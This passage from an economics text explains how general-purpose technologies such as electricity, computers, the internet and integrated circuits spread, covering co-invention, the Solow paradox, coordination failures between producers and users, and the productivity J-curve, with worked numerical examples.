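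Electric cars also lost to petrol cars, although only about 20% of the cars made in the United States in 1900 ran on petrol. The rest were electric or steam-powered. The usual explanation is that petrol cars were cheaper and could travel further. Taalbi and Nielsen tested this with data on more than 36,000 passenger car models made in the United States between 1895 and 1942. They combined each model's specifications with local data on roads, petrol supply and electricity generation to estimate how these conditions affected a maker's choice between electricity and petrol.

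Researchers found that electric cars cost more than petrol cars mainly because makers aimed them at wealthy buyers; petrol cars with similar features cost about as much. By the 1910s, electric cars could travel about 90 miles on a charge, and Anthropocene's *Q* (2021) reports a similar range for petrol cars. Makers of electric cars tended to be in counties that got electricity early and expanded its supply quickly. Paved roads also helped electric cars, whose heavy batteries made them perform poorly on rough rural roads.

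Petrol was easier than electricity to supply without new infrastructure. The Henry Ford's *Horse-drawn Deliveries* describes a wagon with separate compartments for kerosene, lubricating oil and petrol. Households and farms already bought kerosene for lamps and heating, so a seller could add petrol to an existing delivery round. Charging an electric car, by contrast, required a generator or a power line.

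Taalbi and Nielsen then used their model to simulate an earlier spread of electricity, giving the United States of 1902 the electricity supply it actually had in 1917 or 1922. In the simulations, most makers chose electric cars. Bakker (2021), in *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, reports that electric cars would have had 68 to 79% of the market if the grid had developed twenty years earlier. Taalbi and Nielsen consider a divided market the most plausible outcome, with electric cars in cities and petrol cars for touring and the countryside. In their view, the industry had committed to petrol by the 1910s, so the later growth of the grid did not reverse the choice.

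The study measures the link between electricity supply and carmakers' choices better than comparing dates would. But places with early electricity were also likely to have wealthy buyers, paved streets and short journeys, and the researchers may not have accounted for all of these differences. Carmakers also sold cars far from their factories, so the electricity supply near a factory is an imperfect measure of its customers' supply at home.

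The simulated market shares are less certain than the link itself, because they describe an economy that never existed. An earlier grid would have given car owners more places to charge a battery, but it would also have brought cheap power sooner to factories, including those that made petrol cars. If Ford or a competitor had then developed mass production earlier, petrol cars might have become cheap earlier, offsetting some of the electric car's advantage.

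## Computers, networks and the reorganised firm

Computers, like electric motors, were common in workplaces well before productivity growth picked up. In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this the Solow paradox. Later research on firms attributes much of the delay to the time they took to reorganise around computers. In 1987, computers were also too small a part of the economy to raise national productivity growth much.

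### The record behind Solow's remark

American output per hour grew by about 2.7% a year from 1947 to 1973 but only 1.5% a year from 1974 to 1994. Service industries' computer investment per white-collar worker rose several hundred per cent between 1977 and 1989, with no discernible rise in output per worker, according to research by Stephen Roach cited in *Beyond Computation*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt's (2000) review of the evidence. Growth in output per hour rose to about 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, then fell to about 1.3% from 2005 to 2015.

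The way output is measured may explain part of the paradox. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* notes that service industries did most of the investing in computers but showed no clear gains like those in manufacturing. Their output is also harder to measure. For example, bank customers benefit from a cash machine that works at midnight, but the statistics may not count that convenience as output.

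Low spending on computers explains more. Even in 1997, the US spent only about 1.4% of GDP on computer hardware. Quality-adjusted computer prices were falling by about 25% a year, so spending the same share of GDP each year added roughly 0.35 percentage points to growth (1.4% × 25%). Growth-accounting studies put the contribution of computers at about 0.3 points a year in the 1970s and 1980s, and 1.0 to 1.1 points in the late 1990s. The earlier contribution of 0.3 points was too small to offset a slowdown four times as large.

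These studies assume that computers earn a normal return, like any other equipment. They can't show whether a firm gains more from computers when it also reorganises its work. Testing that requires evidence from individual firms.

### A hospital stockroom

Sales representatives at Baxter, a hospital supplier, used to write out orders by hand, at an estimated cost of $25 to $35 per order. Baxter then introduced ASAP, a system that let hospitals order by computer.

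If a hospital starts ordering supplies by computer but changes nothing else, someone in the stockroom still counts the shelves, decides what to buy and enters the order. Each order costs less to process, but the hospital holds as many bandages as before and runs out of them just as often.

Holding less stock required further changes. Baxter needed current data on what was on the hospital's shelves as well as its orders. The hospital had to let Baxter decide when to restock, which meant trusting a supplier with a decision that affected its spending and its patients. Hospital staff gave up much of the stockroom work, while Baxter's staff began designing stockrooms and setting up inventory systems. Electronic invoices replaced paper ones. Baxter then received more predictable orders, and hospitals kept smaller stocks with less risk of running out.

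The ASAP system cost $30 million to build and about $3 million a year to run, and it saved $10 million to $15 million a year. If those savings are counted before running costs, it paid for itself in two and a half to just over four years. Baxter's managers thought they gained even more from extra sales to the 5,500 hospitals that installed it. But sales won from a competitor are not a gain to the economy, unlike smaller stocks and less paperwork.

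Changing the official rules may not be enough if employees keep their old habits. Brynjolfsson and Hitt describe a medical manufacturer they call MacroMed, which bought computer-controlled machines to make a wider variety of products. It also stopped paying workers by the piece and let them schedule the machines. But the workers had learned on the old equipment that stopping a machine to change products wasted time, so they kept making long runs of one product.

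Suppose a machine makes five products in turn, each for a week. The firm must store four weeks' sales of each product to last until its next run. A machine that can change products in minutes could make all five every day, so the firm wouldn't need most of that stock. But if the workers keep to week-long runs, the firm has paid for flexibility it doesn't use.

MacroMed eventually moved the new equipment to a new site, with young employees who knew little of the old methods. Productivity rose so much that managers had the windows painted black to stop competitors from looking in. Competitors could buy similar machines, but they would have had to work out the new methods themselves. Starting at a new site was easier than converting an existing plant, as it had been with electric power in cotton mills.

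### Replacing the mainframe

Bresnahan and Greenstein studied co-invention on a much larger scale. In the 1980s, large organisations ran their payrolls, reservations and bank accounts on mainframes, big central computers that users found hard to work with. By the end of the decade, these organisations could switch to client/server computing, which divides the work between desktop personal computers (the clients) and shared machines (the servers). Many technologists expected them to switch quickly.

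One study followed 12,545 establishments that used mainframes in 1989, nearly 60% of all large-scale computer users in the United States. By the end of 1994, between 42% and 60% of them had begun adding servers, depending on which machines count as servers. Only 15% had removed their last mainframe.

Organisations with the most complex systems had the most to gain from switching away from mainframes, but also the most programs, jobs and procedures to redesign. They should therefore have moved first if dissatisfaction with mainframes drove the switch, and last if co-invention was the main obstacle. Bresnahan and Greenstein measured the complexity of each establishment's computing by its software in 1989.

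Scientific and engineering users, who mainly needed fast calculation, switched to servers early, while complex organisations such as banks, insurers and state governments were among the slowest. The expected wait for a first server differed by more than 25% between a typical scientific establishment and one that had written much of its own complex business software. Cheaper hardware could do little to close this gap, because hardware had historically made up only a fifth to a quarter of a central computing facility's budget.

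Two other popular explanations for the delay had less support. One was that computer departments resisted change to protect their own position. At complex establishments, a 25-percentage-point higher share of in-house software delayed the first server by 10 to 15%, but it didn't delay the removal of the last mainframe. The other was that IBM and its rivals had locked their customers in. Customers who relied on a mainframe maker's own software tended to start later, but they were not consistently slower to finish.

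The study infers the cost of co-invention from the timing of purchases, without measuring the cost itself or any effect on productivity. Caution could produce a similar pattern. A bank whose cash machines must never fail might wait for client/server systems to become more reliable even if rewriting its software cost nothing.

The findings are also compatible with IBM having slowed progress in an earlier period. Bresnahan and Yin (2010), in *Reallocating innovative resources around growth bottlenecks*, argue that IBM's dominance of business computing became a bottleneck because new suppliers could not compete directly for its customers. Minicomputers and workstations first had to improve by serving other users, such as engineers. IBM's dominance may therefore have delayed a good alternative, even though customers could leave fairly freely once one existed.

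### Returns over one year and seven

If firms need years to reorganise around computers, the measured gains should grow over time. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003) tested this in *Computing Productivity* with data on 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. They compared growth in each firm's computer capital with growth in its output and productivity over periods of one to seven years.

Suppose computers account for 1% of a firm's costs, and its computer capital grows by 10%. With a normal return, output rises by 0.1%, just enough to match the extra input, and total factor productivity (TFP) doesn't change. If computers contribute five times as much, output rises by 0.5%, and 0.4 percentage points of that count as TFP growth.

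The firms' returns on computers were about normal over one year, but the contribution of computers was up to five times as large over five to seven years. Brynjolfsson and Hitt attribute the increase to organisational changes that firms made alongside their computer purchases. If they are right, the larger figure is the combined return on computers and those changes, and a firm that bought only the computers should not expect it.

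Errors in the data could explain part of the increase. Mistakes in recording a firm's computers distort a one-year change more than a seven-year change, so they can make short-run returns look too low. The study's records also didn't measure reorganisation directly. Case studies help fill this gap. Brynjolfsson and Hitt's 2000 draft of *Computing Productivity* cites a wholesaler that installed a computerised inventory-management system and then reorganised how it handled stock. Its TFP grew by more than 9% a quarter. The firm held much less of each item but stocked a wider range of items, so its total inventory hardly changed, and a study of total inventory alone would have missed the improvement.

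Susanto Basu and John Fernald found a similar lag across American industries in *Information and Communications Technology as a General-Purpose Technology* (2007). Total factor productivity growth tended to accelerate more in the 2000s in industries whose computer and communications capital had grown quickly in the 1990s. Among industries with similar past investment, those that increased their use of these technologies most in the 2000s tended to have smaller accelerations. This fits the idea that firms divert effort to learning and reorganisation before they benefit, which also underlies the productivity J-curve. But industries differ in many other ways, so the correlation doesn't prove that the earlier investment caused the later acceleration.

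*Return of the Solow Paradox?* (2014), by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues, however, found little evidence that productivity grew faster in computer-intensive manufacturing industries after the late 1990s, excluding computer makers. Where output per worker did rise faster, output fell and employment fell even more. The two studies can both be right, because much of the gain from using computers appeared outside manufacturing, in retailing, wholesaling and finance. Still, heavy spending on computers did not guarantee a gain, even with time.

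### Teams, skills and computers

Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt looked for computers' partners by surveying about 400 large American firms on who made decisions, how skilled employees were and how the firm chose recruits. Firms with more computers gave more authority to individuals and teams, had better-educated workers and screened applicants more carefully for education and training.

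Easier sharing of information may explain the connection. When information was hard to share, it made sense for a few managers to collect it and give orders. Computers can give every team the same sales and stock figures, but the firm benefits only if the teams are allowed to act on the figures and know how to interpret them.

Firms in the top half for both computer investment and decentralisation were 5% more productive, on average, than firms in the top half for only one. This does not by itself establish that the two are complements, because firms with both would also be 5% ahead if computers and decentralisation each raised productivity by 5% independently. Testing for complements also requires data on firms with neither, to show whether computers raise productivity more in decentralised firms than in centralised ones.

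They also found more direct evidence. In firms more decentralised than the median, a given percentage increase in computer capital raised output by 13% more than at the median firm. For example, if 10% more computer capital adds 0.20% to output at the median firm, it would add about 0.23% at a decentralised one. This supports complementarity, but the difference is modest.

*Organizational Redesign, Information Technologies and Workplace Productivity*, which uses data on 6,542 workplaces, points out that the main estimates by Bresnahan and his co-authors cover only 250 firms. It adds that data on whole firms hide differences between workplaces. For instance, a company's headquarters might have most of the computers while its warehouses have most of the self-managing teams.

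### Separating computers from good management

Well-run firms may buy more computers, delegate more decisions and perform better, even if the computers contribute little. Mark Doms, Timothy Dunne and Kenneth Troske found in 1997 that American factories with advanced manufacturing technology had higher productivity and wages, but that this was often true before they installed it.

One remedy is to compare each firm with itself over time, as Damron did with cotton mills, so that its lasting advantages don't affect the estimate. When Brynjolfsson and Hitt did this with their earlier data, the estimated effect of computers fell by about half, while the estimates for labour and other capital changed little. They interpret the missing half as the effect of slowly changing organisation, but it could equally reflect good management in general. The remaining half is harder to dismiss, though a change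 of manager could still distort it, as with the mills.

Another remedy is to find something that affects a firm's computer purchases but has no other connection with its performance. The estimated effect of computers was larger with this method, which counts against the idea that firms simply spend on computers after a good year. But Brynjolfsson and Hitt acknowledge that good measures of this kind are scarce.

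After 1995, productivity growth accelerated in the United States but not in Europe, although firms in both places could buy similar computers. In *Americans Do IT Better*, Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012) studied American multinationals operating in Europe, under European laws and with European workers and customers. These companies got more productivity from their computers than other multinationals did, especially in the industries behind the American acceleration, so conditions in the United States can't be the whole explanation for the difference.

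To check whether American companies had just owned better sites to begin with, Bloom and colleagues followed establishments that changed hands. Those taken over by American multinationals became more productive in their use of computers, while establishments with the same observable characteristics taken over by other multinationals did not. Any effect common to all multinational takeovers, such as new money or a fresh start, should have appeared in both groups.

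To find out what the American owners did differently, Bloom and colleagues combined data on firms' computers with a survey of management practices. They attribute the American advantage mainly to tougher "people management", which covers hiring, rewards, promotion and dismissal. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence from the takeover comparison. A new owner can bring new software, products and managers along with new personnel policies, and American buyers may have picked sites with potential that the records don't show.

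### The internet in cities and small towns

In the 1990s, the commercial internet became another partner to computers by connecting them across firms. The cost of co-invention doesn't fully explain how it spread. Agrawal and colleagues show this with research by Chris Forman, Avi Goldfarb and Shane Greenstein on 86,879 American business establishments in 2000. The research classifies uses of the internet by the expertise they required and by whether they connected an establishment with the outside world.

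| Use of the internet | Example | Where adoption was more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, between establishments | Email | Less populated areas |
| Basic, within an establishment | Internal web pages | No consistent difference |
| Advanced, between establishments | Online sales to other firms | No consistent difference |
| Advanced, within an establishment | Software for planning a firm's resources | Larger cities |

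Co-invention costs were lower in large cities, where firms could more easily find people who knew how to install advanced software and adapt it to the business. But the internet's main benefit was cheaper communication, which was worth most to firms far from their customers and suppliers. For advanced uses that connected establishments, these two effects roughly cancelled out.

This is why Agrawal and colleagues expect each general-purpose technology to spread in its own pattern, depending on both what it offers and the cost of co-invention. Differences in size and industry between city and rural firms are a less likely explanation for the table than the two effects together, because they would have to favour small towns for email and cities for planning software.

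The kind of co-invention a firm needs also depends on who benefits from the technology. Forman and Anne Gron found that insurers adopted the internet faster if they were integrated with their sales agents. Independent agents could use an insurer's online system to find customers and then sell them a competitor's policy. An insurer that relied on such agents might therefore need new contracts as well as new software.

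Norway's broadband programme provides a stronger test of whether the internet and skills are complements. The government had limited funds, so it extended fast connections to different places at different times. In *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet* (2015), Anders Akerman, Ingvil Gaarder and Magne Mogstad used this staggered rollout to compare firms that gained access earlier with those that gained it later. Because the timing depended largely on the programme, it was less likely to reflect how well each firm was managed.

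Broadband raised the productivity and wages of skilled workers but reduced those of unskilled workers. The researchers found suggestive evidence that it complemented skilled workers in abstract, non-routine tasks and replaced unskilled workers in routine ones. The result depends on places with early and late access having otherwise similar prospects, which the researchers could only partly check. If the result holds, firms with few skilled workers had less to gain from broadband, much as hospitals without health-technology workers nearby gained little from electronic records.

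## Why partners are built too little and too late

A firm that reorganises around computers pays the full cost but keeps only part of the gain, because the computers it then buys give makers a reason to improve their machines, which also helps other users. Computer makers have a similar problem, because their customers keep part of the gain from a better machine. Each side therefore invests less than would be best for both together, and may not invest at all if it doubts that the other will.

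### Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg worked this out for one producer of a general-purpose technology and many application sectors. Their model uses these symbols:

- z is the quality of the general-purpose technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip. The producer chooses it.
- w is the price of each unit, and c is the cost of making one more.
- Tₐ is the technological level of application sector a, such as the speed of the computers it builds around the chip. The sector chooses it.
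- Cᵍ(z) and Cᵃ(Tₐ) are the research costs of reaching those levels.
- πᵃ(w, z, Tₐ) is the sector's gain before research costs.

Each sector chooses Tₐ to maximize πᵃ(w, z, Tₐ) − Cᵃ(Tₐ). The producer chooses z to maximize (w − c) times the number of units sold, minus Cᵍ(z). Because of innovational complementarity, a higher z increases the sector's gain from raising Tₐ. Better computers in turn increase chip sales, which makes it worthwhile to raise z.

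No single price gives both sides the right incentive. If the price equals marginal cost, users have good reason to invent, but the producer earns nothing from better quality. A higher price pays for the producer's research but makes users buy less, so they gain less from their own inventions. If the producer could charge every user the full value of the technology, users would have no reason to invent. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg prove that quality and users' technology both end up below the joint optimum, and that the number of sectors adopting the technology is no higher than the optimum. The proof assumes that users together gain at least as much from a rise in quality as the producer does, which is plausible but not certain.

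A simplified example shows how the two shortfalls reinforce each other. Suppose there is only one application sector, the two sides split the value equally, and research costs them z²/2 and T²/2. The value is

V = z + T + ½zT

If the producer and the sector acted together, they would set z and T at 2, for a value of 6, costs of 4 and a net gain of 2. Acting separately, the producer weighs its full cost against half the value, so it sets z = ½ + ¼T, and the sector sets T = ½ + ¼z. Both levels are then ⅔, and the net gain falls to 1.11. The levels fall by two thirds because each side's cutback makes the other's research less worthwhile. Without this complementarity (the term ½zT), keeping only half the value would only halve them.

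### Spillovers between producers and users

The example includes only the spillover between a producer and its user. When a technology has many application sectors, users also affect each other. Transistors went first into hearing aids and later into radios, televisions and computers. Every hearing-aid maker that bought transistors helped pay for improvements that computer makers later used, but it had no reason to take the computer makers' benefit into account.

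This second spillover limits what a contract can achieve. If a producer and one user make a binding agreement to invest more, the other users also get a better technology. So each user would like others to make such agreements and bear the cost. Stronger patents for the producer don't solve the problem either, because they raise its share of the value by reducing the users' share.

Partners are also built late when the producer and users of a technology can't foresee what the other will build. In another version of the model, the two sides take turns inventing, and each invests more at every turn if it can predict the other's next step. For example, personal-computer makers in 1991 expected Intel to release its next microprocessor the following year, with about two million transistors and at least twice the performance. They could start designing computers for it, but couldn't test them until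 they had the chip.

### A two-player investment game

Suppose a producer and a user must each decide whether to invest, without seeing what the other does. Investing costs 3. A side that invests receives 5 if the other also invests and 1 if it doesn't. A side that doesn't invest receives 0. The table gives the net gains, with the producer's first.

| | User invests | User doesn't invest |
|---|---|---|
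| Producer invests | 2, 2 | −2, 0 |
| Producer doesn't invest | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

If both sides invest, each gains 2, and either would give up that gain by pulling out. If neither invests, each gains 0, and either would lose 2 by investing alone. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, meaning neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. A side that cares only about its average gain will invest if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to invest.

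Confidence is enough to solve the problem in this game because the best possible outcome is for both sides to invest. But in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, even the best equilibrium has too little investment, because neither side receives the full return on its research.

The game also depends on each side choosing without seeing the other's choice. If the producer could invest first and show the user what it had built, the user would gain 2 by investing too, so the producer could invest safely. But this works only if the producer knows that such a user exists and what it needs.

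### A large early buyer

A large buyer can make it safe to invest first. If the buyer added 3 to what a lone investor receives in the game, investing alone would bring in 4 and cost 3, so each side would invest regardless of what it expected the other to do.

The American government played this role for the integrated circuit, which combines several transistors on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first one in 1958. Private customers were sceptical, according to *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988). IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor maker, decided against using integrated circuits in its new 360 series of computers. But in 1962 NASA chose them for the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer, and the Air Force soon did the same for the Minuteman II missile. The Apollo computer programme used 200,000 of them at $20 to $30 each,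 according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, or $4 million to $6 million in all.

| Year | Total sales of integrated circuits | Government share |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | 100% |
| 1964 | $41 million | 85% |
| 1966 | $148 million | 53% |
| 1968 | $312 million | 37% |

Government purchases kept growing, but private purchases grew faster, from nothing to almost $200 million in six years. Slomovic's figures for the first years are estimates, and other sources give somewhat different shares, but the pattern is clear. In *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, Mowery (2011) puts the government's share at only 10% by 1978.

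Military orders helped create this private market by making the devices cheaper. Mowery cites an estimate that each doubling of total past output reduced the production cost of early semiconductor devices by 20 to 30%. At that rate, a tenfold increase in past output would cut the cost by 52 to 69%. The armed services also required a "second source", another company able to make an identical device, so the firms that won the first contracts had to share their designs and production knowledge, which spread the benefits to other firms.

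### Owners, contracts, standards and shared facilities

When one company owns both a technology and its partner, it can count the gains to both. AT&T owned the Bell telephone network, a manufacturer and Bell Laboratories, whose research director wanted electronic devices to replace mechanical switches as telephone traffic grew. Bell Laboratories invented the transistor in 1947, and Slomovic reports no evidence that military demand played a significant part. The telephone network's demand was large enough to justify the research.

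But AT&T did not own the makers of radios, missiles or computers. The federal government sued the company under antitrust law in 1949, and the 1956 settlement led it to license its semiconductor patents to anyone at nominal rates. Common ownership had helped produce the transistor, and licensing then let other industries build on it.

Separate owners can coordinate through long-term contracts, as when railways gave Western Union exclusive use of their land in return for free telegraph service. Those contracts covered things both sides could describe, such as poles, land and messages. A contract for an invention that nobody has yet designed is much harder to write and enforce.

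Standards help each side predict what the other will build. In 1987 fourteen American companies founded Sematech, a research consortium, and the federal government initially paid half of its $200 million annual budget. The members were competitors and never shared sensitive manufacturing know-how as planned, but Mowery explains that they did agree with their suppliers on technical standards and on "roadmaps" covering the next five years. A roadmap lets an equipment maker start designing a machine before the chips it will make exist. American companies' market shares began to recover by the early 1990s, but Sematech's contribution is disputed because Japanese manufacturers were in decline and new Korean and Taiwanese manufacturers were buying American equipment.

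Public infrastructure spreads a fixed cost over users who could not justify paying it alone, as roads do for truck owners. MOSIS, a chip-making service that grew out of a programme at the US defence research agency DARPA, did this for chip designers. The Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy 1980-2025* (2025) explains that MOSIS placed several projects on one wafer, the silicon disc from which manufacturers cut chips. If a production run costs $50,000, 25 projects can share it for $2,000 each. Sharing wafers let designers test an idea before they had enough customers to fill one.

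### How people find the missing partner

All these remedies require someone to know which partner is missing. Three scholars who studied why technologies develop in clusters disagree about who discovers this and how.

The Swedish economist Erik Dahmén called a group of activities that depend on one another a "development block". In *Schumpeterian Dynamics*, Dahmén (1983) explains that parts of an unfinished block may be unprofitable, which creates an opportunity for firms that can supply what is missing. Entrepreneurs sometimes plan several parts of a block together, but more often they notice a gap through the market. The refrigerated railway car arguably filled such a gap in the long-distance meat trade.

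If Dahmén is right, the existing parts of a block should become more profitable when the missing one arrives, and firms should aim much of their inventing at filling the gap. Evidence that profits don't respond, or that inventions appear regardless of such gaps, would count against him. This is hard to test because researchers must identify the gap without relying on the invention that filled it. *Development Blocks and Industrial Transformation* (Carlsson and Henriksson, 1991) reports that a senior colleague steered Dahmén towards a general survey of Swedish industry, partly because he doubted that anyone could trace the blocks. *Development blocks in innovation networks* (Taalbi, 2017) later introduced a method that combines the histories of individual innovations with statistics on links between industries.

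The historian Thomas Hughes gave more weight to the people who run a whole system. In *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electrification, he borrowed the military term "reverse salient" for a component that has fallen behind the rest, the way part of an army's front line can. Edison's low-voltage direct current, for example, needed too much copper to supply distant customers cheaply. Engineers concentrated on such weaknesses. If they couldn't correct one within the existing system, a rival system might, as alternating current did.

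If Hughes is right, we should see research shift from one component to another as each becomes the main limit. His account would be wrong if engineers mostly improved components that were already ahead, or if managers recognised the weak component only after someone else had replaced it.

In *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms* (2009), the economist Carlota Perez looks for regularities in how technological revolutions unfold. These are much larger clusters, each covering several industries. According to Nuvolari's summary of her theory in *Understanding successive industrial revolutions*, each revolution has an installation period, when exuberant investment leads to a major financial crisis, and a deployment period, when the new system reshapes production. The theory therefore predicts that wide use follows a crisis, so a revolution that spread throughout the economy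 without one would be evidence against it.

Nuvolari objects that major technologies last too long to fit neatly into successive waves of about fifty years. In British mining and manufacturing, steam power's share of the capital stock rose from 3% in 1800 to 10% in 1870 and 12% in 1907, when electricity was already spreading. This objection applies less to Perez's surges than to regular cycles of economic growth, because the surges can overlap and need not appear in national output figures. But she identifies only five main technological systems, so it is easy to choose dates that fit the theory.

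### Finding partners without a plan

Sometimes nobody can see the missing partner in advance. Bresnahan (2010), in *Generality, Recombination and Re-Use*, argues that inventors usually know their own business but not what people in other industries need or could invent. If an invention is worthless without a partner, its inventor's expected profit is roughly

V × λ × K − r

where V is the value of the two inventions together, λ is the inventor's share, K is the probability that the inventor gives to the partner's appearing, and r is the research cost. Suppose V is 100, λ is 0.4 and r is 20. If K is 0.6, the inventor expects a profit of 4 and goes ahead. If K is 0.1, the expected result is a loss of 16. Even giving the inventor the whole value would leave a loss of 10, so stronger patents can't make up for not knowing about the partner.

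Bresnahan describes a "circuitous route" around this problem. An inventor starts with a narrow use whose needs are obvious. Once the product is on the market, people elsewhere can see what it does and combine it with their own inventions. The US Army paid for ENIAC, an early electronic computer, to calculate firing tables for artillery. Companies that sold office machines later saw how computers could handle business records, which was a much larger market. The makers of early personal computers aimed them at hobbyists, homes and schools, and outsiders then invented the spreadsheets and word processors that made them useful in offices.

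The internet succeeded where several planned systems had failed. Banks, newspaper publishers, and telephone and computer companies spent years building closed online services, but most attracted few users. FedEx could let customers track parcels on the open internet without asking anyone's permission. Bill Gates pointed out in a 1995 email, quoted by Bresnahan, that FedEx would have had to negotiate with Microsoft to offer the same service on Microsoft's closed network.

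Falling prices also help users and producers coordinate. The price of a kilobit of computer memory fell from over $4 in the early 1970s to less than one cent about two decades later. Electronic circuits then replaced clock gears and other mechanical parts, even where the circuits needed many more components to do the same job. In the game, if the cost of investing falls below 1, either side can profit by investing alone, so the equilibrium in which neither invests disappears.

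This is a strong argument against the idea that every general-purpose technology needs a central plan, but a weaker one against public support, since government money paid for early computers and much of the internet's development. Planning can also work once the necessary knowledge exists. IBM knew its business customers well and successfully planned a family of computers, software and storage for them. Bresnahan also accepts that a direct route would be faster than the circuitous one if a single person knew both what was possible and what customers wanted.

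### Backing the wrong partner

Governments face the same lack of knowledge. In the 1950s the American armed services ran several programmes to make electronics smaller. The Navy spent about $5 million on Project Tinkertoy, which met its technical aims but was obsolete by the time it finished. The Army spent $26 million on its Micromodule programme, and the Air Force pursued an approach called molecular electronics. According to Slomovic, the integrated circuit did not fit into any of these programmes, and Kilby invented it without government funding.

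The programmes still showed companies that the armed services wanted smaller circuits. The prospect of large orders worked rather like a prize that Texas Instruments could compete for with its own design. The government was also better at finding good suppliers through its purchases than through its research contracts. In 1959, new companies received only 22% of federal semiconductor research contracts but made 63% of all semiconductor sales. Paying for performance lets a buyer benefit from a solution it didn't foresee, provided it knows what it needs and will buy from unfamiliar firms.

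The government had much less influence once other customers dominated the market. In 1980 the Defense Department began a programme to develop very fast chips for military use. It expected to spend just over $200 million over six years, but the programme took ten years and cost nearly $900 million. Slomovic reported in 1988 that the programme's first phase had met its technical goals, but that attempts to put the new chips into weapons had failed. Mowery judges the programme a failure overall.

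### The size of the coordination failure

Nobody seems to have estimated how much output is lost because producers and users of general-purpose technologies fail to coordinate. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg proposed an equation that relates productivity growth to producers' research spending, users' research spending and the two multiplied together. They did not estimate it, partly because it is hard to identify all the sectors that use a technology and to find data on their research. If the multiplied term had a positive effect, that would be evidence of complementarity, but it would not measure how far investment falls short of the best level.

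A delay counts as coordination failure only if it lasts longer than the costs of switching justify. For many owners of steam-powered factories, waiting was sensible.

Some evidence comes from Franco Malerba's comparison of semiconductors in the United States and western Europe, which Mowery quotes. American military support was much larger, especially in the 1950s, and concentrated on development by companies, while European governments put more money into research at public and university laboratories. Britain was also cutting its missile programmes as the United States expanded its own. American companies became the leaders, but the United States also had a larger private market for computers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of military purchases.

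Slomovic sets out a more sceptical view, that telephone networks and larger computers would have created the industry anyway and the government brought it forward by a few years at best. Even a few years could be valuable. At a discount rate of 5%, delaying a constant, permanent stream of benefits by three years reduces its present value by about 14%. But the three-year delay is a guess, and a full calculation would also subtract the cost of the programmes that backed the wrong designs.

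## Why productivity can stall before it rises

While people develop the partners a new technology needs, they aren't making goods for sale, so output may fall for a time. Alternatively, total output may stay steady while official statistics miss part of it, which produces the pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. In either case, productivity growth can pick up later, but a slow start is not in itself evidence that it will.

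### Workers who leave production

*A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (Helpman and Trajtenberg, 1998) models an economy in which a better general-purpose technology arrives from time to time. Each one needs its own components, which are inputs designed to work with it. Firms keep using the old technology until enough components exist for the new one to match it.

A simplified version of the model has the formula

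Output = q × n × L

where q is the quality of the technology, n is the number of components available for it and L is the number of workers in production. Suppose there are 100 workers, and the old technology has a quality of 1 and ten components, so output is 1,000. A technology with a quality of 2 then arrives, without any components.

1. Ten workers leave production and develop one new component a year. The other 90 continue with the old technology, and output falls to 900.
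2. After five years, the new technology has five components. It now yields 10 per worker (2 × 5), as much as the old one, so firms switch.
3. Each further component raises output. With six, output is 1,080, above its original level for the first time.
4. Once there are ten components, the developers return to production and output reaches 2,000.

Output is below its old level for six years and eventually doubles. The slump depends on three assumptions. First, old components must not fit the new technology. If five of the ten components did fit, firms could switch at once. Second, the developers must come from production. If they had been developing components for the old technology instead, output would stop growing for a while but would not fall. Third, each developer must expect others to supply the remaining components, because one component is useless alone.

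In the model, output falls even if statisticians count the developers' work as investment, because component makers have some monopoly power and charge more than their costs. Suppose each production worker makes goods worth 10 but earns 5, and the rest is profit. If statisticians value the ten developers' work at its cost, it adds 50, so total output is 950, 5% lower than before. Without the profit margin, wages would be 10, the developers' work would count as 100, and total output would not fall.

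The example also assumes that the whole economy starts at the same time. In *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (1996), Helpman and Trajtenberg model sectors that adopt the technology one after another. Each adoption causes a slow phase and then a recovery, and a "second wave" of research brings sustained growth once every sector has adopted. Staggered adoption could make a national slump hard to see. If ten equal sectors each lost 10% of their output, one after another, national output would be down only 1% at any one time.

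### The productivity J-curve

In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) instead attribute the stall mainly to measurement problems. A new technology requires intangible investment. Official statistics count the workers and equipment that firms use to make this investment, but miss much of the investment itself. Measured productivity is therefore lower than actual productivity while firms are investing. Later, the intangible capital helps produce goods that the statistics count, and measured productivity grows faster than actual productivity.

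Growth accounting shows how the error arises. Suppose a firm's workforce and ordinary capital stay constant. Its total output is Y, which the statistics count, plus U, its uncounted intangible investment. If the accounts included everything, they would satisfy

(1 − u) × gY + u × gU = gA + s × gH

Here u is the share of U in total output, and s is the share of total income that the uncounted intangible capital H earns. Each g is a growth rate, and gA is true growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Because the counted inputs don't change, the statistics treat all growth in Y as TFP growth. Rearranging the equation gives

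Measured TFP growth = gA + s × gH − u × (gU − gY)

The last term lowers measured growth when uncounted investment grows faster than counted output, as it does early on. The middle term raises measured growth as the stock of intangible capital builds up and starts to yield services. Both terms are zero if uncounted investment grows at the same rate as counted output and the stock has stopped growing.

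The table shows a firm that spends $2.5 million worth of its workers' time redesigning its processes. The example holds the firm's true efficiency constant to isolate the measurement error. Each $1 million of intangible capital yields $0.2 million of output a year, starting the year after the investment, and none of it wears out.

| Year | Total output ($m) | Uncounted investment ($m) | Counted output ($m) | Measured TFP | True TFP |
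|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 1.0 | 9.2 | 92 | 100 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 99 | 100 |
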